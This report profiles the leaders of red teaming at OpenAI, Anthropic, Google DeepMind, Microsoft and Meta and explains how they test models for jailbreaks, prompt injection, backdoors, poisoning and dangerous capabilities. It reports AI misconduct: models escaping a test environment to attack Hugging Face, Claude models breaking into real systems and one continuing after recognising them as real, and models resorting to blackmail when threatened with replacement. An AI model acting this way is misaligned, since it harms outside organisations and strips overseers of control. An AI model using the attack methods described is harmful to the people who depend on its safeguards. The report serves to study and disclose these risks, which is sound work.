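# Leaders of red teaming at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

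## Who has led red teaming at the five companies, and what does the job cover?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an attacker or a careless user might. AI companies pay people to test their own models and products this way, mostly before release. The people who have led this work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta came from network security, government, neuroscience and social research, and they do not all define red teaming the same way.

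The term "red team" comes from the military. During the Cold War, the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies, according to Ray's 2024 article for Microsoft, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*. People in computer security adopted the terms a few decades ago. A security red team attacks its own company's systems as a real attacker would, so that the company can fix the weaknesses before someone else finds them.

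The machine-learning industry was slow to adopt red teaming. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar recalled in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* (2025) that people in the industry shrugged when researchers fooled an image-recognition system into taking a panda for a gibbon. He had founded an AI red team at Microsoft in 2018, which he calls the industry's first, and staffed it with security experts. Chatbots broadened the job because a model can do harm without a security breach. By August 2023, Microsoft was using "AI red teaming" to cover stereotyping and the glorification of violence as well as stolen models and poisoned data.

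### Three jobs under one name

The job closest to the term's origins is attacking a product as a hacker would. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, described such an exercise at Google as simulating an attack from end to end. The team decides who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do, and then plays that role. The example in the talk was a crime group trying to get past a filter that uses machine learning to catch abuse. Everything is in scope, including the origin of the training data, the files in which a model arrives, and prompt injection. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, make it act against its user's wishes.

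To probe a model for harmful output, a tester talks to it and tries to draw out abuse, bias or dangerous advice, without breaking into any system. The tester often looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Brunner and colleagues called this work adversarial testing rather than red teaming, because each attack stands alone and targets one safety policy. Microsoft and OpenAI don't make this distinction. At OpenAI, Ahmad (2024), in *Red Teaming AI Systems*, counted failures in normal use as well as deliberate misuse. Microsoft's testers did the same with the Bing chatbot, asking what it might say to someone who meant no harm.

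Much of this probing is now external or automated. External red teaming is done by people outside the company, usually experts with early access to a model. Automated red teaming uses AI models to generate and refine attacks on another model or its safeguards.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can enable severe harm, such as by helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Siva Kumar gives the example of a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. Testers often look for uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources such as a search engine. Refusals interfere with these tests because they hide what the model can do. To judge the biological risk of its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI therefore gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request. The specialists worked through their own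 scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves.

That example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), in which the company explicitly distinguishes such probing from red teaming. It uses "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards. Anthropic uses the term in nearly the opposite way. Its Frontier Red Team studies what models can do, while its public safety goals have listed attacks on its own safeguards separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had compared with the work of outsiders seeking rewards for finding them. A reader who compares two companies' "red team results" may therefore be comparing how well one company's safeguards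 hold up with what another's models can do.

The jobs also lead to different responses. Engineers can patch a flaw that a hacker could exploit, and they can retrain or filter a model that insults people. When testers find a dangerous capability, the company usually has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Companies make that decision under a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties stricter safeguards to the capabilities found in their models.

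### The people in charge

Few of these leaders have the same job. Some run a team with "red" in its name, while others run a programme of outside testers, all of a company's safety work, or one technical part of that work.

| Leader | Company and unit | Title or role | In post | Where the unit sits | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Head | From November 2022 | Anthropic Institute, since March 2026 | July 2026 |
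| Ram Shankar Siva Kumar | Microsoft, AI Red Team | Founder; partner research director | From 2018 | Apart from the teams that build the products | July 2026 (as a member of the team) |
| Tori Westerhoff | Microsoft, AI Red Team | Principal director, operations and dangerous-capability testing | By 2025 | As above | 2025 |
| Daniel Fabian | Google Red Teams | Head | Leading security, privacy and machine-learning red teams by 2023 | Google security | August 2026 |
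| Mikel Rodriguez | Google DeepMind, "ReBl" (red/blue) team | Lead | By 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2023 |
| Lama Ahmad | OpenAI, red teaming and outside assessments | Policy researcher; later technical program manager | By March 2024 | Policy Research; she later moved to Trustworthy AI | March 2024 for red teaming; 2025 for Trustworthy AI |
| Saachi Jain | OpenAI, safety | Head of safety | By August 2026 | Research | August 2026 |
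| Cyrus Nikolaidis | Meta, safety evaluations | Tech lead | Joined the lab in June 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | April 2026 |

Graham came to Anthropic from the UK government, where he was a special adviser to the prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022. He led on AI, research funding and technology security, and says he conceived and wrote the country's National AI Strategy. Before that he took an Oxford doctorate in machine learning. In the CV he gave Congress in December 2025, he lists 15 researchers on his team and dozens of outside contractors, working on cybersecurity, biosecurity and model autonomy. He also describes himself there as responsible for "evaluating and enhancing" advanced capabilities, so his work goes beyond testing. He was still leading the team in July 2026, according to *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026), a Fox Business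 report.

Siva Kumar's field was the use of machine learning in security, and he signs himself "Data Cowboy". He founded the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of threats to machine-learning systems, and wrote a book on the subject, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*. *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, a profile from NACD, the US association of company directors, gives his title as partner research director and lists posts at Berkeley, the University of Washington and Harvard. His byline on *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) shows he was on the AI Red Team in July 2026 but doesn't give his rank.

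Siva Kumar's team began in 2018. Ray's original article, Microsoft's 2023 post and Siva Kumar's own column all give that year, although a version of Ray's article carried by the Brazilian software association ABES gives 2019.

Forough Poursabzi, of Microsoft's AI ethics organisation Aether, was leading separate studies of whether generative models could harm people. According to Ray, her group and Siva Kumar's team combined to form today's group, adding a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. Westerhoff studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale, then worked as a national security consultant and as a strategist in virtual and augmented reality. She told Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that neuroscience was her way into the field, because so much of hacking a chatbot resembles manipulating a person.

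Google and its AI research lab, Google DeepMind, have had separate red team leaders. Fabian, a former red teamer and penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), signs *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026) as head of Google Red Teams. Rodriguez ran a combined attack and defence team at DeepMind, and had earlier helped lead AI red teams for the US Defense Department. The record of his DeepMind post is from 2023, so it may be out of date. Safety researchers elsewhere in the lab, such as Mary Phuong and Toby Shevlane, developed its dangerous-capability evaluations.

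Ahmad is the only leader here trained in social research. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Lama Ahmad*, she took a degree in social research and public policy at NYU Abu Dhabi, studied the ethics of data-driven technology at a United Nations lab in Jakarta, and then worked on Facebook's programme for opening its data to researchers. In March 2024 she was leading OpenAI's red teaming and its other outside assessments. Later that year the organisers of a machine-learning conference listed her as a technical program manager for Trustworthy AI. SoLaR's *Speakers & Panelists*, from a 2025 workshop, lists her on the same team, giving a talk on third-party assessment. Neither describes her as head of red teaming, and it is unclear whether she still leads it.

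At Meta, Nikolaidis describes himself as a tech lead on safety evaluations, a narrower role than heading a red team. He built the first version of Instagram's feed ranking before he turned to security. Since 2023 he has worked on tools that detect jailbreaks and on CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cybersecurity risk in language models. Joshua Saxe was CyberSecEval's senior author. For the April 2026 launch of Meta's Muse Spark model, Nikolaidis worked on monitoring the model in use and on new tests of its content.

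### Where the teams sit

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, who became head of public benefit. Two other research teams moved with it: Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effect on jobs. The institute's task is to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds its models, and Anthropic started by hiring a legal fellow and two economists for it. Lobbying and policy work stayed in a separate Public Policy organisation, which Anthropic enlarged at the same time under Sarah Heck.

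The Frontier Red Team now shares an institute with economists and social scientists, but it does not report to the people who argue Anthropic's case to governments. Whether a testing team belongs there is debatable, but the move fits the team's stated aim. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes that aim as speeding up coordination on AI safety by producing evidence of emerging risks and building early versions of defences. Its intended readers are officials and other companies.

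Microsoft's AI Red Team reports its findings to colleagues before launch and does not fix what it finds. Westerhoff compares the team to an indicator light on a car, which shows that something is wrong. Other staff measure how serious the problem is, and the product's engineers are the mechanics. The team is separate from those engineers, but the value of its work depends on whether they act on it. Fabian's teams at Google likewise serve the company's defenders. For instance, he wants them to find out whether Google's alarms go off fast enough to catch an attack by AI agents.

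OpenAI has split red teaming between teams and moved it more than once. In the first half of 2026 it was advertising for someone to lead automated red teaming in Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks (OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*), and for a lead on biological red teaming in Intelligence and Investigations, which catches abuse of its products (OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*). OpenAI had moved an earlier head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other work, and Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company was offering $555,000 a year for a new one. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as head of Preparedness in February 2026.

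He held the post for about five months. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TNW that the team still exists (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety into its research division. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

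The two accounts conflict, but in both, a senior person inside an existing team is responsible for each kind of danger. TNW fairly presents the case for that arrangement, which is that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may have more effect. The drawback is that it is harder to tell who made a given decision. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold that the company calls critical, and it has not said who decided this. Jain is the most senior person it has named for dangerous-capability work. It is unsettled who runs red teaming in OpenAI's narrower sense of attacking safeguards.

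## How do Anthropic and Google DeepMind test for dangerous capabilities, and what do their leaders conclude?

The frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds in advance, but test results often fall between them, and then someone has to make a judgement. This happened at Anthropic in February 2025, shortly before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The trial that delayed a release

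Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a biological weapon. Participants in its trial had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring one. A control group had only the internet, while the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

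Anthropic tested its own employees and outsiders from a company called Sepal. The outsiders averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model. Individual results varied widely, and one employee scored 91%, but nobody produced a convincing plan free of critical mistakes.

Before the trial, Anthropic registered an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign that the model needed safeguards at "ASL-3", the next of its AI Safety Levels. It also considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times and expected significant additional risk from five times. It had worked out these two thresholds for a real-world trial and reused them for the written one, where the higher threshold was out of reach. The control groups averaged about a quarter of the points, so even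 perfect plans from every assisted participant would have scored only about four times as high.

Anthropic's other biology tests gave mixed results. The model beat human experts on a set of virology questions with images. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. It scored 69.7% on a long virology task, where Anthropic would rule out the danger below 50% and rule it in above 80%.

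Five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara when they got worrying results from the trial. They spent hours in their hotel room analyzing the data but still could not say whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held the release for ten days. This account comes from Hvylya's retelling of a March 2026 TIME investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) adds that senior safety staff took their concern to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in mid-February, days before the planned launch.

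Anthropic then released the model under its existing safeguards, ASL-2. It published a firmer conclusion than the team's first reading, saying the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. But it also saw a substantial probability that the next model would need ASL-3, and it sped up work on filters for weapons-related requests.

The next major model, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025 and had an uplift of 2.53 times in the planning trial, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025). This was still below 2.8, but Anthropic applied ASL-3, adding real-time filters and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls this a precaution, taken because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people, though nobody had shown that it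 would.

A good written plan is also not enough to produce a weapon. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic protocols, and it saw no uplift from Claude. The group with only internet access also did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that hands-on know-how may be less of a barrier than many experts think. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle that question. By September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

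### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic now describes its most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. It now calls this capability level CB-1 and keeps ASL-3 protections on these models. For instance, it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities at release and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 5.

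The harder decision now is whether a model has reached a higher level, CB-2, at which it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to build a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only whether a model can stand in for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which defeats the purpose of committing in advance.

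CB-2 is also harder to test for than CB-1. A company can recruit novices for a two-day trial, but few people are qualified to judge a plan for a novel weapon. In an outside review of the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion relies heavily on human testers. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Anthropic has also loosened its wider policy, even as its tests have become more demanding. Early in 2026, according to The Next Web, it adopted a version that commits it only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

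### Graham's case for early warning

Logan Graham sees the Frontier Red Team as an early warning system. He told Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, that his team, unlike a security red team, protects society from Anthropic's own products. It tries to work out how someone could use a model to cause harm, and what models will be able to do a year later.

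In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), Anthropic's team reported that Claude had gone in a year from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On one public set of these challenges, Claude solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5%. The team judged that models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security, but it called the trend an "early warning" sign. It also argued that testing to a plan lets Anthropic develop AI faster, because the company can prepare its safeguards in time.

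Jack Clark, who oversaw the team, told Goldman that such tests were the basis for Anthropic's statement to the White House that it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027". He wants the findings published so that others will work on the risks too. Graham believes no other team has the explicit job of finding these risks as fast as possible and telling the world. In December 2025 he testified at a hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud security, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

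Four months later, his team's findings led Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from the public. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that the model was too powerful for general release, The Next Web reported. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected cyber defenders, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Graham, whose team launched the project, told Fox Business that it had been "a major success", according to Revell, and praised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's part in deciding which repairs should come first. The team also runs an opt-in service that looks for flaws in open-source software, Anthropic says.

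In the same interview, on 23 July 2026, Graham called for the whole industry to work with governments on testing standards. He wants developers to test models before release and share what they learn, so that people can judge whether a model is safe. The interviewer raised an experiment in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Graham considered it a good indicator of capabilities that were "just now becoming real", and said models were sometimes doing strange things inside real companies. He also thought progress might be speeding up, and saw this as a reason for more testing and more careful releases.

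### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguards matter a lot once a company treats a model as dangerous. Anthropic's research on whether they work began with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), in which Deep Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful answers out of models of three sizes and four types. They published the nearly 39,000 attempts. Among models trained on human feedback, it was harder to get harmful answers from the larger ones. The other types showed no clear trend with size. The study dealt mostly with offensive or harmful talk, and its crowdworkers had no special knowledge of weapons.

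Mrinank Sharma led later work on a narrower problem, the "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of questions. He and his colleagues built *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters trained on artificial examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. In a public test in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak. Similar filters, which check both users' inputs and the model's answers, became the core of the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4.

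Anthropic has since automated much of the attack with a jailbreak-finding system, which it finished in October 2026. In February it had set the goal of doing at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic says it expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but it finished almost three months early. It compared the system with the bounties it had run between April and September on its biological weapons filters, using eight questions on each of three generations of filter. Across these 24 pairings, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while people took weeks or months.

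This is a strong result for automated red teaming, although Anthropic both built the system and judged the contest. It is less reassuring about the filters, because an attacker with a similar system might be able to find weaknesses in two days, as a defender now can. Anthropic set the goal partly with such attackers in mind, including states with large teams.

Some failures don't involve a jailbreak, and testing a filter doesn't reveal that someone has turned it off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a setting meant for internal use had switched off its biological filters for contractors, along with the logs that would have shown what they asked. About 50,000 people had that access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Many of the vendors who hired them could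 not have screened out even a CB-1 threat.

### Google DeepMind's approach

Researchers at Google DeepMind helped set out the reasoning behind these tests. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers have to test deliberately for dangerous abilities because they can't fully predict what a general-purpose model will learn. They proposed testing both what a model can do, such as mounting cyberattacks or manipulating people, and whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user controlled it or that it had harmful aims of its own. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, how to secure it and what to tell outsiders.

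The paper acknowledged that the harm a model does also depends on the world around it, that testers can overlook a capability, and that a deceptive model might hide one. Much of Anthropic's difficulty with its biology trial comes from the first of these limits.

Mary Phuong and colleagues put the programme into practice in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas:

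- persuasion and deception, in conversations with human participants;
- cybersecurity, including capture-the-flag exercises;
- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself on other machines;
- self-reasoning, meaning the ability to reason about its own situation and change it.

The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities, but they flagged early warning signs. Of the capabilities tested, persuasion was the most developed. Those models are long out of date, so the study is now most useful as a template for testing newer ones.

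Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues addressed a weakness of the cyber tests. A model that solves isolated puzzles may be little help in a real attack, which has many stages. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical patterns of attack. They then built 50 challenges around the stages where attackers run short of skill, time or money, because AI matters most if it reduces what one of those stages requires. They concluded that the models of the day were unlikely to give attackers a breakthrough by themselves, and found that existing tests had neglected how attackers avoid detection and keep their access.

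Google's framework has a grey zone similar to the one that troubled Anthropic. Below each "critical capability level" is an alert threshold, and a model that reaches it gets a closer look. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, as did Gemini 3 Pro that November. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level, but that judgement is a year old and does not cover later models.

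### When the tests reached real systems

Goldman quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told the Wall Street Journal he doubts that anyone has "a method of safely and effectively testing" these systems. Events in July 2026 gave more reason to doubt that the testing is safe.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Two days later, on the day of Graham's Fox Business interview, Anthropic began checking its own records and halted all its cyber evaluations. Its staff went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet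 access, but the machines were online. The models mistook the real systems they came across for part of the exercise.

Each incident involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after identifying the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 first considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was not. It released harmful code that ran on 15 real machines, one of them at a security company. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic found the pattern encouraging because the newest model behaved best, but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

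Anthropic regards the episode as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude used access that had been left open. The distinction is fair, but it does not support the company's claim to be watching closely. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. thezvi cited this to criticize Anthropic's August risk report, which relies partly on monitoring to argue that the company would spot a seriously misbehaving model.

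Captain Compliance reported in *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* that Anthropic had resumed external cyber testing with stronger isolation, real-time monitoring and stricter rules for its partners. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It gave METR wide access to records and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5, so the problem extends beyond one company or contractor.

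Clark's best answer to Russell addresses the "effectively" half of his doubt. He told Goldman that models can't game the team's cyber tests, because the tests are unpublished, and that scores on them keep rising. That answers the worry that a model has memorised the answers, but it doesn't show how a score translates into harm, and Anthropic has said it is unsure of this for biology. The tests are better at showing that a new model is more capable than the last one than at showing that it is safe.

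### The charge of marketing

In 2025 the Frontier Red Team was part of Anthropic's policy division under Clark, while the company's other safety teams reported to technical leaders. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that this arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, was more approving, saying that companies known for safety win trust and help to shape the rules. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie".

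Clark said that placing the team under policy was a "very intentional decision", because its evidence should inform public debate as well as the company's own choices. He accepted that the work might enlarge the market for AI but said that its main purpose was safety. In 2026 the team moved to the Anthropic Institute, which separated it from the lobbyists but kept it under Clark.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, offered Goldman a more practical test: whether Anthropic will put national security ahead of its business when its own staff raise a real concern. The ten-day delay in 2025 was a small example of Anthropic doing so. Keeping Mythos from the public was a much larger one because it meant turning away paying customers, although calling a model too powerful to release is also strong advertising for it. The weaker commitments in the 2026 policy count against the company because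 they make its restraint depend on what its competitors do.

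## How did Microsoft and Google adapt security red teaming to AI?

The security red teams at Microsoft and Google were at first concerned mainly with how easily someone could attack the machine learning that companies already relied on. People testing for dangerous capabilities worried more about what a powerful model might help someone do.

### An undefended technology

Siva Kumar had evidence of the problem well before ChatGPT. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and government.

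Even so, almost nine in ten said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. (The figure is 25 of 28 in the paper's introduction but 22 of 25 in its detailed results, because three government bodies did not answer satisfactorily.) Only five organisations had working knowledge of such attacks, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, busy with phishing and malware, said it "looks futuristic". Many analysts used free toolkits and assumed that companies like Google and Facebook had already hardened them.

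The sample was small, left out startups and leaned towards organisations that take security seriously, so the typical company may have been even less prepared. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that an organisation's defences depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to be targeted. This helps explain the earlier result, since few companies will pay to stop an attack that seems futuristic.

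Siva Kumar and his colleagues wanted to apply software security practices to AI, including a shared catalogue of attacks and regular red teaming. They credited Facebook with the industry's first AI red team, but Siva Kumar now claims that distinction for Microsoft. In 2023 he took the argument for AI security to a wider audience in *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, written with the security researcher Hyrum Anderson. The title refers to an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to mistake it for a speed limit sign.

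### What GPT-4 changed

The 2020 survey covered only failures caused by a malicious attacker, and Siva Kumar's team had built its tools to test for the same kind of failure. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), he recalls that the team's tool "broke" when GPT-4 arrived. Attacks that had worked on earlier systems did not work on large language models.

In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool for attacking older kinds of machine learning. Microsoft (2024) explained that it did not suit generative AI because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The products also vary widely, from standalone chatbots to features inside other software that handle images or sound, and testers have to look for offensive or false output as well as security flaws. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, told CSO Online that an attack might work once in 100 attempts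 or 90 times. Testers therefore need to find out how often an attack succeeds, as well as whether it can.

Siva Kumar says that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other well-resourced hackers. His team now also plays "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users with no special training found many of the most important jailbreaks.

Some harm involves no attacker. Sherrets cites an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, which led to a court case against the airline. Pete Bryan, the technical lead of Microsoft's AI Red Team, says the job now requires people who think deeply about psychosocial harm and the spread of misinformation. The team has added a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist.

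### A common form for every attack

In January 2025 the team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. That week, in CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, Siva Kumar said customers were tired of high-level principles: "Show me tools. Show me frameworks."

The paper describes every attack in five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and its impact. The actor may be a criminal or an ordinary user, so the same form can describe both a scam run with a language model and a chatbot that responds badly to someone in distress.

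One of the paper's five case studies concerns an application that uses generative AI to process video:

- **System:** the whole application, including the ordinary software around the model.
- **Actor:** a malicious user.
- **Technique:** the testers worked out which video-processing software the application relied on, then uploaded a file designed to exploit a known flaw in it.
- **Weakness:** the software was out of date and allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly.
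- **Impact:** an attacker could reach internal resources and gain privileges they should not have.

Nobody had to fool the model. Siva Kumar told CRN that if a company leaves such a library unpatched, an adversary "is not going to break in. She's going to log in." *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes the field for concentrating too narrowly on flaws in models, and testers who examined only the model would have missed this flaw.

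The paper draws eight lessons, several of which discourage laboratory methods. It advises testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. Testers rarely need to calculate the exact change to an input that will fool a model, because a well-worded prompt is often enough. Standard safety benchmarks can't cover kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet. People also disagree about what is harmful, and a model may be riskier in one language than another, so some judgements need subject experts.

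### What PyRIT automates

Testing every kind of harm by hand, in every format and several times each, would take too long, so Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT. The free toolkit began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts. A tester chooses the target and the goal and supplies some harmful prompts. PyRIT can generate more prompts and disguise them, for instance by translating, encoding or rephrasing them. It sends them to the target, and a scoring program, often another language model, judges each reply. In a longer attack, an attacking model writes each new message based on the target's last reply until it reaches the goal. PyRIT stores every exchange for people to examine later.

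The main gain is speed. In one test of a Microsoft Copilot, the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks.

In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) also tried the toolkit on Gandalf, a game in which players persuade a chatbot to reveal a password. The toolkit beat the first four of ten levels. However, the published transcripts show that on the third level, the scoring model counted an answer as correct even though Gandalf had left a letter out of "WAVELENGTH". An error like that could distort the results of a safety test.

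Microsoft's red team also used PyRIT to test the Phi-3 models before their release. It spent six weeks testing them in 15 categories of harm, playing both an unskilled attacker and a moderately skilled one. Whenever it found problems, the developers trained the model further and the red team tested it again. Harmful answers became less common in every category. The paper acknowledges that the measured rates of harmful answers overstate the danger to ordinary users, because the testers wrote their prompts to provoke such answers.

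For Phi-3, the team's testers ran the more skilled conversations by hand, including those that begin harmlessly and escalate step by step. PyRIT could already run that type of attack, so using people was partly a choice, and the division of work has probably shifted since. Microsoft's more lasting reason for keeping people involved is that they decide what to look for. PyRIT can show where a model is weak within the categories it is given, but Microsoft still relies on manual probing to find blind spots.

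### Expertise the team doesn't have

On 27 July 2026 Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents. He argued that finding many of the riskiest failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras in India welcomed the attention to local risks in places with few resources.

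Some of the labs study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Microsoft attached no conditions to the gifts because it did not want to steer the research towards its own products. That protects the labs' independence, but it also means Microsoft can't count on them to test what it most needs tested. The alliance therefore has a second part, a network of outside specialists who can join Microsoft's red teaming directly.

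### Google's six attacks

Google's AI Red Team concentrates on simulating attacks and leaves finding bad answers mainly to product engineers and a separate Trust and Safety team. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) set out the six types of attack they considered most realistic.

| Attack | How it works | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
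| Prompt attack | The attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads | Invisible text in a phishing email tells an AI filter that the email is legitimate |
| Training data extraction | The attacker gets the model to repeat what it has memorised | Someone begins a sentence about a colleague's absences, and an email tool completes it from private messages |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters the model so that a trigger produces a chosen result, or hides harmful code in its files | A student retrains a grading model to reward any essay containing "Serendipity" |
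| Adversarial example | A carefully designed change to an input makes the model misread it | Someone adds noise to a selfie, and an app takes them for a celebrity |
| Data poisoning | The attacker corrupts the material from which the model learns | Someone buys expired web domains and fills them with praise for a politician |
| Exfiltration | The attacker steals the model or copies its behaviour | A rival passes its customers' queries to the original model and trains its own on the answers |

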